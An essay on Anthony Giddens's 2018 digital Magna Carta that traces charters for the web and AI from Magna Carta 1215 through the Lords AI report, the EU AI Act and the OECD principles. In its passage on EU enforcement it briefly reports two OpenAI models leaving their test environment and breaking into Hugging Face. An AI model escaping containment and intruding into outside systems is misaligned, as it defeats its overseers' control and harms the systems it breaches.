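# Anthony Giddens's digital Magna Carta and other charters for the web and AI

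## Calls for a digital charter before Giddens, 2014–2017

Anthony Giddens is a British sociologist, a former head of the London School of Economics and a member of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. In 2018, while serving on the Lords select committee on artificial intelligence, he wrote in The WorldPost that big tech companies were "the new kings" and that citizens needed "a Magna Carta for the digital age". The five points of his charter ranged from developing AI for the common good to never giving it autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. A charter here means a public text that states rights or limits on power, whether or not it has legal force. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, had already made the comparison to Magna Carta in 2014, and a conference of AI researchers had drawn up principles for their field in 2017.

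### The Magna Carta of 1215

King John of England taxed his barons for years to fund the recovery of lost lands in France, but his campaign there failed in 1214. The next spring, a group of barons renounced their allegiance and took London. John met them in June 1215 at Runnymede, a meadow beside the Thames, and granted Magna Carta to make peace. It limited the payments he could demand from his barons and promised free men protection from unlawful imprisonment. Most historians now see it as a bargain between a king and his leading subjects rather than a grant of rights to everyone.

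The barons expected John to break his word as soon as he left Runnymede, so the charter included clause 61, the "security clause". The historian Nigel Saul describes it in Magna Carta 800th's *The 25 Barons of Magna Carta*. The barons would choose twenty-five of their number to watch over the charter. If the king or his officials broke it, the complaint went to any four of the twenty-five. If there was no redress within forty days, the full committee could seize the king's castles, lands and possessions until he made amends. The barons took this method from the common law, which let a creditor seize a debtor's goods to force payment. By agreeing to the clause, John authorised armed action against himself. Most of the committee's members were his hard-line opponents, and none was a churchman.

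The settlement lasted ten weeks. In clause 61, John had also promised not to seek release from the charter from anyone, but in July 1215 he appealed to a powerful ally, Pope Innocent III. John had surrendered England to Innocent in 1213 and received it back as his vassal, for a tribute of 1,000 marks a year. Innocent annulled Magna Carta on 24 August 1215 on the grounds that the barons had extorted it by violence and fear (Katherine Har, *Papal Overlordship of England*, British Library, 2015), and civil war followed.

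John died in October 1216 and left a nine-year-old heir, Henry III. Henry's supporters reissued the charter in 1216 to win over the rebels, and again in 1217, but they dropped clause 61, which had let a committee of barons enforce the charter by force. In 1225 Henry issued the definitive version in his own name. That text, translated in The National Archives' *Magna Carta, 1225*, has no committee of barons, and it records that Henry's subjects gave him a fifteenth of their movable goods in return for their liberties. Later kings confirmed the charter, and Edward I put it on the statute book in 1297. The version that lasted therefore had no armed enforcers, but a king who needed taxes had reason to renew it. Its terms were also exact enough for a subject to tell when the king had broken them. For example, an earl's heir paid £100 to inherit a whole barony, and a royal officer who took someone's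 two-horse cart owed ten pence a day.

Later charters can be compared with Magna Carta by asking whom they bind, what they demand and who enforces them. The 1215 charter bound the king and his officials, demanded a long list of specific concessions, and relied on twenty-five barons with soldiers to enforce it. Clause 61, which gave the barons this role, is an extreme example of an enforcement clause, the part of a text that sets out who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. Modern charters rarely have anything like it. A charter is binding if a court or regulator can enforce it. A non-binding charter relies on promises, reputation or peer pressure.

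### Berners-Lee's call of March 2014

On 12 March 2014, twenty-five years after he drafted his first proposal for the web, Berners-Lee told the Guardian that the web needed its own Magna Carta. "We need a global constitution – a bill of rights," he said in the interview, which Jemima Kiss reported in *An Online Magna Carta* (2014).

Surveillance was Berners-Lee's most immediate worry. The year before, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, had revealed how much the agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, collected about ordinary people. Berners-Lee had been an outspoken critic of both agencies. He also feared for the web's neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike, whoever sends it. He argued that open government and good democracy required an internet that people could rely on "without worrying about what's happening at the back door".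 He warned that states and companies might divide the web into separate territories, each with its own rules for censorship or commerce. He also wanted copyright law reviewed, which he thought served film producers and did nothing to protect everyday conversation.

Berners-Lee proposed a set of principles covering privacy, free speech and "responsible anonymity", a phrase left undefined in the interview. Web We Want, a campaign by his World Wide Web Foundation, would ask people in each country to draw up their own digital bill of rights. He hoped that public institutions, officials and corporations would support these statements. Regulation would differ from place to place, but a shared document could set an international standard.

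The proposal is clear that it is meant to restrain governments and companies, but it is otherwise much vaguer than the 1215 charter. It lists subjects where Magna Carta set sums of money, and it names no enforcer. Berners-Lee relied on public pressure, saying, "The key thing is getting people to fight for the web". The plan for national bills of rights could have led to something firmer, since a parliament could turn such a bill into law. After calling for a global Magna Carta, the Web Foundation also urged supporters to invest in change at national level.

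One objection came the same day, in a comment piece published by the Society for Computers and Law, a British body. In *A Magna Carta for the Web?* (2014), the writer shared Berners-Lee's anger about surveillance but thought a charter should not be limited to the web, because people want freedom from intrusive monitoring, and access to information, whatever medium they use. The point has some force, because a right that holds only online invites arguments about what counts as online. But the objection concerns only the charter's scope, and leaves open who would enforce a wider one.

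### What the campaign produced

The campaign generated much discussion but no single charter. In April 2014 Berners-Lee joined a panel on the idea in São Paulo with Frank La Rue, the United Nations' special rapporteur on free expression, and Gilberto Gil, Brazil's former culture minister, as Global Voices Advox reported from the event. That September the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed annual meeting, hosted a workshop in Istanbul titled *Crowdsourcing a Magna Carta for the Web We Want* (2014).

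The Web We Want campaign's archive, *Internet Charters*, contains nine posts from July 2014 to February 2016. They cover a public consultation on an Italian internet bill of rights, a policy workshop in Guatemala, a discussion at a university in Durban and efforts to agree on internet rights in Africa. This fits the campaign's aim, set out by Renata Avila in *The Web We Want*, of strengthening local groups, especially in the developing world. The posts describe other people's charters, or plans for them. The last post, *Digital Constitutions Since John Perry Barlow's Cyberspace Declaration* (Larsen, 2016), still described a web Magna Carta as something to be created.

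The British Library came closest to producing a finished text in 2015, when it marked the medieval charter's 800th anniversary with a "Magna Carta for the digital age". HuffPost UK's *Why Do We Want 'The Web We Want'?* credits the idea to Berners-Lee. Thousands of students aged 10 to 18 suggested clauses, and the library put more than 500 of the clauses online. Over 30,000 visitors then voted for their favourites, according to the library's announcement, *Censorship and freedom of speech make the list for Magna Carta* (2015). One popular clause said that the web "will not sell our personal information and preferences for money". Others ruled out mass surveillance, government censorship and companies paying for control.

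The students had cared most about safety and cyberbullying, according to a BBC story archived by News Sniffer as *Digital Magna Carta 'Top 10' clauses revealed*, but voters preferred clauses against surveillance and censorship. The content of a crowd-written charter depends heavily on who makes the final choice. The popular clauses may not match how people behave. HuffPost UK noted that advertising based on tracking kept growing, which suggests that many users accept tracking in exchange for online services. The project was educational, and its charter bound nobody. Berners-Lee did not launch a text of his own until November 2018. Common Dreams' *'Magna Carta for the Web'* (2018) reprinted that declaration, which led to his Contract for the Web a year later.

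### Earlier internet bills of rights

Berners-Lee had joined a discussion that was already about twenty years old. Even the name had a precedent in the "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age", which Celeste (2023) traces to 1994 in *Internet Bills of Rights*. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". In it he told the governments of the industrial world that they had "no sovereignty where we gather" and asked them to leave the internet alone.

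Later drafters mostly gave up on that separation and asked for protection. The United Nations' World Summit on the Information Society, which met in 2003 and 2005, encouraged many of them. Redeker writes in *Towards a European Constitution* that civil society groups published declarations before, during and after the summit, including the Internet Rights Charter of the Association for Progressive Communications.

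*Towards Digital Constitutionalism?* (Gill, Redeker and Gasser, 2015) is the standard survey of calls for a digital charter. It compares thirty initiatives from 1999 to 2015 and proposes the term "digital constitutionalism" for attempts to set out a fairly comprehensive list of rights, principles and rules of governance for the internet. The sample includes advocacy statements, official positions of intergovernmental organisations and proposed legislation, so some of the texts were much more likely than others to become binding. Gill and her colleagues were still fairly hopeful, writing that principles that had once looked radical had "begun to crystallize into law".

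Larsen, summarising the survey for the Web We Want site, reported that freedom of expression, privacy and access to the internet were the rights that appeared most often. Drafters also became more specific about privacy after Snowden's disclosures. Free speech and privacy were on Berners-Lee's list too, so the content of his call was fairly conventional, but he brought his name, an anniversary and an image that newspapers could use. The survey also makes his hope for one global constitution look harder to fulfil, because two decades of internet politics had produced plenty of drafts but no body with the authority to adopt one for everybody.

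### The Asilomar AI Principles of January 2017

The next text came from people who build the technology. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, brought leaders from academia and industry to Asilomar in California for a conference called Beneficial AI. Biologists had met at the same site in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from different organisms. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose three founders all spoke or sat on panels at the 2017 conference, described it as a sequel to the institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico (CSER (2017)).

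The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers tried to find out whether AI researchers had a shared vision. They collected proposals from existing reports on AI, merged those that overlapped, and surveyed the attendees before the conference to revise the list. At Asilomar, small groups argued over each principle, sometimes producing several versions of it. The organisers then polled everyone on every version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

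That is a high level of agreement, though only among the people the institute had gathered. It also favours wording that few could reject, and signers could still read the same sentence in opposite ways. Principle 19, for example, advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took it as a reason to prepare for maximally capable systems. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist but disliked its hint that superhuman AI was close, considering that a distraction from job losses and terrorism.

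The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) fall into three groups:

- **Research issues (1–5)** cover the goals, funding and culture of research, and ask rival teams to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety.
- **Ethics and values (6–18)** include safety, transparency, privacy, shared prosperity, human control and autonomous weapons.
- **Longer-term issues (19–23)** deal with catastrophic risk, self-improving systems and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

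Four principles matter most for the comparison with later charters. Under principle 10, on value alignment, developers should design highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values" for as long as they operate. Under principle 16, on human control, people "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Principle 18 reads in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Principle 23 permits superintelligence only if it serves "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefits everyone, not just a single country or company. The institute took a harder position in September 2025, when it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

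Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, supported principle 18, the sentence on weapons, and had signed a 2015 letter against such weapons. But he argued in SSEC's *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that economic and political races in AI, which the sentence left out, could also do great harm. He feared that the promised shared prosperity could amount to subsistence payments for people who had lost their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of large AI systems. Under principle 5, teams should avoid racing at the expense of safety, but the principle does not address ownership.

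Berners-Lee and the Asilomar researchers both addressed privacy, and Asilomar's principle 12 gives people a right to access, manage and control the data they generate. But Berners-Lee spoke for users and wanted to limit what states and companies could do to them. The researchers were mainly setting terms for their own work, so their text is closer to a professional pledge than to a bill of rights. One practical advantage of a pledge is that its signatories can carry out at least part of it themselves. However, no laboratory can stop an arms race between governments, and principle 18 does not specify who should prevent one.

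The drafters also included no enforcement clause, so nothing happens to a signer who ignores the principles. Anyone can sign on the institute's website, which now has 5,720 signatures. The site divides signers into AI and robotics researchers and "other endorsers". It has no list of companies, although Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president at IBM Research, signed.

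## Giddens's 2018 charter and what Britain did with it

The charter that Giddens presented in The WorldPost came out of a parliamentary inquiry. In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the Lords AI committee), and Giddens was one of its thirteen members. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), on 16 April 2018. Nathan Gardels described the report as "just released" in *Artificial intelligence will sharpen the East-West divide*, his editor's round-up for the week Giddens's article appeared, so the article dates from late April or early May.

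### The argument of the article

Giddens, in *A Magna Carta for the digital age*, divides the history of AI into three phases. Governments and universities dominated the first, from Alan Turing's wartime computing to the late 1980s. Silicon Valley dominated the second, with its motto "move fast and break things". Giddens thought the third was just beginning, and that the state and the wider public domain had to become involved again. Creatori di Futuro's *Una Magna Carta per l'era digitale*, an Italian version of the article, dates the second phase from the collapse of the Soviet bloc in 1989, after which market forces were unrestrained. It also extends the royal metaphor by describing the people whose data the companies collect and manipulate as the new monarchs' subjects.

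Giddens wanted the state to take an active role again because he thought digital technology was damaging democracy, with online movements challenging or even displacing the main political parties. He argued that governments should repair past mistakes without losing the industry's dynamism, and manage the coming wave of AI before it arrived. The charter was meant to guide governments and public agencies in both tasks.

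He also supported data trusts, which let organisations share data under agreed rules, and wanted citizens to have a direct say in running them. His main example was the National Health Service, because researchers need patient data but patients need privacy. He called for an urgent global summit of political leaders to agree a common framework for ethical AI. He expected agreement to be difficult because Russia was using fake news as a weapon and China was close to taking the lead in AI.

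### Five points and five principles

Giddens presented his five points as the committee's own. They follow the five principles in paragraph 417 of the Lords report, but he reworded most of them.

| Subject | Giddens's article | Lords report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI should be developed "for the common good" | AI should be developed "for the common good and benefit of humanity" |
| Intelligibility | AI should be intelligible and fair, so that users can easily understand the terms on which their personal data will be used | AI should "operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness" |
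| Privacy | AI should "respect rights to privacy" | AI should not diminish the "data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities" |
| Education | AI should rest on far-reaching changes to education, including a critical perspective online | All citizens have a right to education that lets them "flourish mentally, emotionally and economically" alongside AI |
| Power to harm | AI should never have autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings" | The same, in almost the same words |

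The first point keeps most of its meaning in the rewording. On privacy, the committee's version is broader, since it protects families and communities as well as individuals. That matters when a system draws conclusions about a whole neighbourhood without exposing any one resident's records. The committee words only one of its five principles, the one on education, as a right of citizens. Technology companies could also do least about that principle, because governments run most schools.

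The biggest difference is over intelligibility. For Giddens, this means only clear terms for the use of personal data. The committee set a stricter standard in paragraph 105, which calls it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could have a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks, the many-layered systems behind most recent AI. Under Giddens's version, a bank could tell a customer how it uses her data and still be unable to say why its software refused her a loan. Giddens (2020) raised this problem in *Algorithms*, a Lords debate on automated decisions in the public sector, when he asked how anyone could achieve accountability for systems "whose reasoning is opaque to us".

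The fifth principle sounds absolute in both texts, but the committee's recommendations on weapons are much more cautious. At the time, twenty-two countries supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the British government opposed one. The committee took no side on a ban, but asked the government to bring its definition of an autonomous weapon into line with other countries' within eight months. Britain counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and a drone that chose its own targets might not meet that test. A government could therefore endorse the fifth principle and keep developing weapons that most of its allies would call autonomous.

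Giddens also made the committee sound tougher on big technology companies than it was. He wrote that it called for "radical intervention" to help break down their data monopoly. In paragraph 129 of its report, the committee urged the government and the competition regulator to "review proactively" how the companies use data and whether they are monopolising it. In the same paragraph it welcomed their investment in Britain, and its stated worry was the effect of their dominance on British start-ups.

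The witnesses had disagreed about how serious the problem was. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that data monopolies did not exist because people who give their data to one company can also give it to another. That is true of a customer's address, but much less so of years of search records or a map of who knows whom, which a new company cannot ask people to hand over again. Another witness compared the companies to robber barons and thought nothing could be done about them.

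### A code with a seal of approval

The Lords AI committee called "blanket AI-specific regulation" inappropriate for the time being and left the work to existing regulators in each sector (paragraph 386). Some witnesses had wanted a dedicated regulator, but few could say what rules it should enforce. Jerry Fishenden, an expert on digital government, pointed out that if the law covered only "AI" software, some suppliers would stop calling their products AI.

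The committee instead proposed a voluntary AI code of conduct for public and private organisations in every sector. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a new government advisory body, would draw it up "with a degree of urgency", with contributions from the Alan Turing Institute and the industry-led AI Council. The code would start from the five principles and add checklists, with worked examples, for the people who design and use AI. It would also ask organisations to consider setting up ethics boards.

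Under paragraph 418, the code would have no statutory force, "at least initially". An outside body such as the CDEI could check whether signatories followed the code, advise them on how to improve and, in extreme cases, withdraw its seal of approval. The committee added that the code could later become the basis for law.

The committee had heard good reasons to doubt that voluntary measures would work. When members asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia how his company made sure that staff followed its ethical principles, he struggled to answer. The committee warned that company principles could become "a meaningless box-ticking exercise". The software entrepreneur Mike Lynch argued in written evidence that voluntary measures were impossible because people had not agreed on what was acceptable and would each interpret the open questions differently. He thought only law and regulation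 would work. But Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor, thought that companies with ethics boards and clear principles would attract more customers.

Lynch's argument is strong against a code of five short sentences but weaker against one with detailed checklists and an outside body that interprets them, since that body's rulings could gradually build up the precedents he found missing. A legislator would also need some agreement on what is acceptable before writing a law. Burbidge's argument depends on customers being able to leave, which is least likely where a company has the kind of dominance Giddens complained about.

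The comparison with Magna Carta also fails here. Giddens wrote of governing kings, but the code would have governed only the companies that chose to join it. King John had little choice, and clause 61 let the barons seize his castles. The harshest penalty under the AI code was losing a badge, and the committee's proposal didn't require one for any licence or public contract, so a search engine that most of the country already uses could do without it.

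### Few replies to Giddens

Published responses to the article mostly repeat it. In his blog post *The charter for AI*, Mark Carrigan (2023) lists the five points and says he looks forward to exploring them. Gardels repeated them with approval and wrote that the Lords had called for "a global charter", although the committee had recommended a British code and an international summit. Gardels was not a detached reader, because he had ties to Giddens. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Anthony Giddens*, Giddens had sat on The WorldPost's advisory council, and he and Gardels later co-chaired the project behind the Berggruen Institute's *Renewing Democracy in the Digital Age* (2020).

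Cory Doctorow (2018) made the most useful criticism, although he did not mention Giddens. In *Big Tech*, a column for the science fiction magazine Locus, he attacked the idea of turning technology companies into constitutional monarchs. He argued that reformers who do this accept the companies' right to rule and then ask officials to place modest limits on it. Expensive rules may even protect these companies. Google and Facebook can pay for the copyright filters that a proposed European law would require, while a small competitor cannot.

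Doctorow wanted governments to make the companies smaller by forcing them to sell parts of their business and limiting their acquisitions. He also wanted to let users move their data to rivals and let outsiders connect their own services to Facebook without its permission. Giddens also wanted to break up data monopolies, so Doctorow's objection applies more to Giddens's metaphor than to his programme. It applies more strongly to the committee, which left the companies' size to a review. Doctorow's point about compliance costs matters less, because companies can ignore a voluntary code at little expense.

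### Giddens's later speeches

The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018. In his speech (reproduced by Parallel Parliament as *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*), Giddens agreed with the committee's chairman, Tim Clement-Jones, that the large digital corporations "must be brought to heel". He wanted citizens to regain control of their personal data, and he wanted weapons designed so that people stayed in charge of them. He also asked how far the government's new AI bodies had progressed. He did not mention the charter or Magna Carta. He had already told the Lords in September 2017, before the committee's report, that digital corporations must answer to democratic processes, and quickly.

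In the November speech Giddens also said there were "good logical reasons" why AI would never match or surpass human intelligence, though he did not give them. AI has since advanced a long way towards matching it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that came from work with the company's AI, Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof. Current systems still fall short of skilled people in some everyday professional work, but that is a much weaker claim than saying that logic prevents AI from ever matching them.

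By 2023 Giddens sounded less certain. In *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a Lords debate held eight months after the launch of ChatGPT, Giddens (2023) said "we have never seen anything like this" and imagined that machines might replicate human consciousness and even improve on it. He did not wholly accept that AI threatened humanity's existence, because science depends on social institutions that machines cannot simply replace. He also observed that start-ups, rather than the huge digital corporations, were driving much of the innovation. If so, a charter aimed at the corporations that dominated in 2018 would have missed some of the companies leading AI development in 2023.

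### The government's reply

The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), published in June, agreed that Britain did not need a blanket AI law. The committee had also asked for a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The government did not say whether it would hold one, and instead listed its new AI bodies and a funding package worth up to £0.95 billion.

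On the AI code, ministers replied that "high level themes" were emerging and that the CDEI would identify "the measures needed". They neither promised a code nor rejected one. Near the end of its response, the government acknowledged that it had answered recommendations about the CDEI only in part or not at all, because a consultation on the body's role was still to come. It was more direct about explainable AI, politely refusing paragraph 105. It argued that too much emphasis on transparency might deter development, and that transparency could be "prohibitively difficult" for deep learning.

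The government already had its own Digital Charter of January 2018, though this was a "rolling programme of work" to agree rules for the online world, so that people would have the same rights there as offline. One of its seven parts covered the ethics of data and AI. The Lords AI committee thought the Digital Charter might grow into the AI code but saw "reasons to be sceptical", since an earlier ethical framework for government data scientists had made little progress after its launch in 2016. Ministers also published their 2019 plans on online harms as part of the Digital Charter. These plans became the Online Safety Act 2023, which binds social media companies and search engines and lets the regulator Ofcom fine them.

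The AI code depended on the CDEI, which never became strong enough to enforce one. The minister Matt Hancock had told the committee that the CDEI would not be a regulator, although the government planned to give it a basis in statute. In February 2020 Giddens was still asking whether it would have regulatory powers. That December the Lords Liaison Committee, which follows up earlier inquiries, reviewed progress in *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*. The report found that organisations had written plenty of ethical principles and now needed to put them into practice. It asked the CDEI to publish national standards for developing and using AI ethically, which was close to asking for the AI code again.

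The CDEI published reviews and guidance, but no cross-sector code with a seal of approval. The government never gave the CDEI its statutory footing, and in February 2024 renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

### The Bletchley summit

Britain hosted a global summit in November 2023, four years after the committee's deadline, bringing states, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding agreement to work together on identifying the risks of the most capable AI models.

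Getting American and Chinese ministers to sign the same text on AI was an achievement, and Giddens had expected it to be difficult. But the text was narrower than the "common framework for the ethical development and deployment" of AI that the committee had wanted. The committee had also asked for civil society to take part as equally as possible, but more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including trade unions, complained in an open letter that the summit shut out the people most affected by AI. The summit probably happened more because of ChatGPT's sudden success than because of a recommendation from 2018.

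### A bill and a statutory code

Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer who sat on the committee with Giddens, later decided that Britain needed a general AI law after all. His private member's bill had its first reading on 22 November 2023. SCL's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill has first reading in the House of Lords* (2023) explains that it would have created an AI Authority to monitor how regulators dealt with AI. It would also have required organisations that develop or use AI to test it thoroughly and be open about it. Holmes, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, told the Lords at the second reading, "It is time to legislate and to lead." The bill passed the Lords but fell when the 2024 general election was called. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, without government backing, and it did not get through the Commons.

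Britain instead has a legal duty to write a code. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers instruct the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, to prepare codes of practice on topics they choose, according to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*. Ministers used this power the following spring to require a code on the use of personal data in AI and automated decision-making. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026) reports that the regulations took effect on 12 May 2026.

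The code will be non-binding guidance on existing duties, as Beyond the Vote (2026) notes in a summary of correspondence about the regulations. It must include guidance on children's data and will not cover the intelligence services. The regulations leave AI undefined so that the Commissioner can keep up with the technology.

This is still firmer than the AI code of 2018. The Commissioner can enforce the data protection duties that the new code explains, and those duties apply whether or not an organisation signs up. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) advises any organisation subject to British data protection law to start documenting now how it uses AI in decisions about people. That includes companies that bought their tools from others and foreign companies that offer AI-enabled services to people in Britain. But the new code is about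 personal data, so it can give effect to Giddens's points on privacy and intelligibility but can do little for the other three.

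## Three texts of 2019: the EU guidelines, the OECD principles and the Contract for the Web

While British ministers were deciding what to do about the AI code, three larger groups published their own charters. Experts appointed by the European Commission released ethics guidelines in April 2019. The governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in May, and Berners-Lee's foundation launched its Contract for the Web in November. All three texts were non-binding. By late 2026 the European Union had turned much of the experts' text into law, and governments were still reporting on the OECD principles. Berners-Lee's foundation had closed.

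### The EU ethics guidelines

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, adopted an AI strategy in 2018. Later that year it set up a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to draft ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. The Commission had no plans for a new law at the time, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (Smuha, 2025). Smuha, now a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, coordinated the group's work.

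The experts addressed their guidelines to everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI. They set seven requirements, most of which *Recital 27* of the EU's later AI Act explains briefly:

- **Human agency and oversight:** AI serves people as a tool, and people can control it.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** systems cope with faults and resist tampering.
- **Privacy and data governance:** developers follow data protection rules and use good data.
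- **Transparency:** people can trace and explain what a system did, and know when they are dealing with AI.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** systems avoid unfair bias and give people equal access.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** AI benefits everyone and does not waste resources.
- **Accountability:** organisations allow audits and offer redress when something goes wrong.

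The guidelines came with a list of questions for organisations to ask about their own systems, such as whether operators had a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation. After companies and others tried out the list, the group published a revised version in July 2020, with an online tool. The list was close to the checklists the Lords AI committee had wanted for its AI code, but without the outside body or the seal of approval, and organisations did not have to tell anyone if their answers were poor.

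### From guidelines to the AI Act

The Commission soon changed its mind and decided to legislate. Smuha gives three reasons: the expert group had pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society organisations demanded mandatory rules, and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission also feared that member states would pass conflicting laws of their own. It published a draft AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The guidelines were therefore only one cause of the law, and the expert group's work on legal gaps may have mattered as much as its seven requirements.

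The Act refers to the guidelines in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before the binding articles of an EU law. Under Recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 describes the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. The guidelines are still voluntary for systems such as spam filters and video games.

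The Act treats high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, differently. Under the guidelines, the company selling the software could ask itself whether a person was overseeing the results. Under the Act, it will have to provide for human oversight, manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep automatic logs, register the system in an EU database, and show that the software is accurate and secure. These duties closely match the experts' requirements on oversight, robustness, data and transparency. The rules on data are the main ones that address fairness, and none of the duties corresponds to the requirement on societal and environmental well-being.

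The Act also bans some uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and harmful manipulation and deception. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a national authority. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### New powers and delayed duties

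Legislators added rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to the 2021 draft after ChatGPT's launch. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish summaries of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order the provider to correct problems and have the model taken off the market. Fines for these providers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission has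 also opened separate complaints channels for the public and for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

That makes the AI Office the nearest modern equivalent of the twenty-five barons, though a small one. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator on the day the powers took effect. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. National enforcement was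 behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight member states had named their single point of contact to the Commission, a step due the previous August.

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, it did so because the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The seller of the recruitment software now has until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. Makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI, such as toys and medical devices, have until August 2028.

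The delay has a practical justification, but it affects the duties that most resemble the 2019 guidelines. The recruitment company will not have to provide human oversight until more than eight years after the experts called for it. The Omnibus also tightened the rules by adding a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

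### The OECD AI Principles

On 22 May 2019 the OECD's governing council adopted the first AI standard agreed between governments. More than fifty experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society did the preparatory work in four meetings. The standard is a Recommendation, which is "not legally binding" but politically commits governments to do their best to follow it.

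The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) addresses both governments and "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in developing or running AI systems. It asks both to follow five principles:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
2. respect for human rights, democratic values and the law, which covers fairness and privacy
3. transparency and explainability
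4. robustness, security and safety
5. accountability

The OECD addressed five further recommendations to governments alone. It said governments should invest in AI research, support the data and computing that AI needs, adapt their regulations, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally. So the OECD was trying to promote AI as well as restrain it. It suggested that governments consider data trusts, which Giddens had also favoured.

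Under the OECD principles, AI actors should explain the factors behind a decision in plain language "where feasible and useful", which leaves a lot of room for judgement. A bank with an opaque lending model would fail the Lords AI committee's stricter test of a full explanation, but could argue under this wording that an explanation was not feasible. It should still give a rejected customer enough information to challenge the result, which may be more useful to her than an account of how the model works.

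By December 2023 all 38 OECD members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine, had adhered to the Recommendation. Digital Watch's *OECD updates its AI Principles* counts 47 adherents at the 2024 revision, including the EU. In June 2019 the G20 leaders had also welcomed principles drawn from the text. The G20 includes Russia and China, whose conduct had made Giddens doubt that a global agreement would be easy. Principles this general, with no penalties, were easier to agree on than the common framework he wanted.

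Governments revised the OECD principles in May 2024, partly because of generative AI. They added references to misinformation and environmental sustainability, and called for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that behave badly.

To follow progress, the OECD invites officials in some seventy jurisdictions to report their AI policies twice a year, and publishes the responses in an online database. The OECD (2024) counted 1,020 initiatives in the database in January 2024, and 41 adherents with a national AI strategy. It concluded that governments were putting the Recommendation into practice. But the OECD was assessing its own text, and it relied largely on what governments reported about themselves. The numbers also measure activity rather than results, and many governments would have funded AI research without any encouragement. A journalist or an opposition politician can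 use the database to see how little a country has reported, but a government that does nothing faces no consequence beyond that embarrassment.

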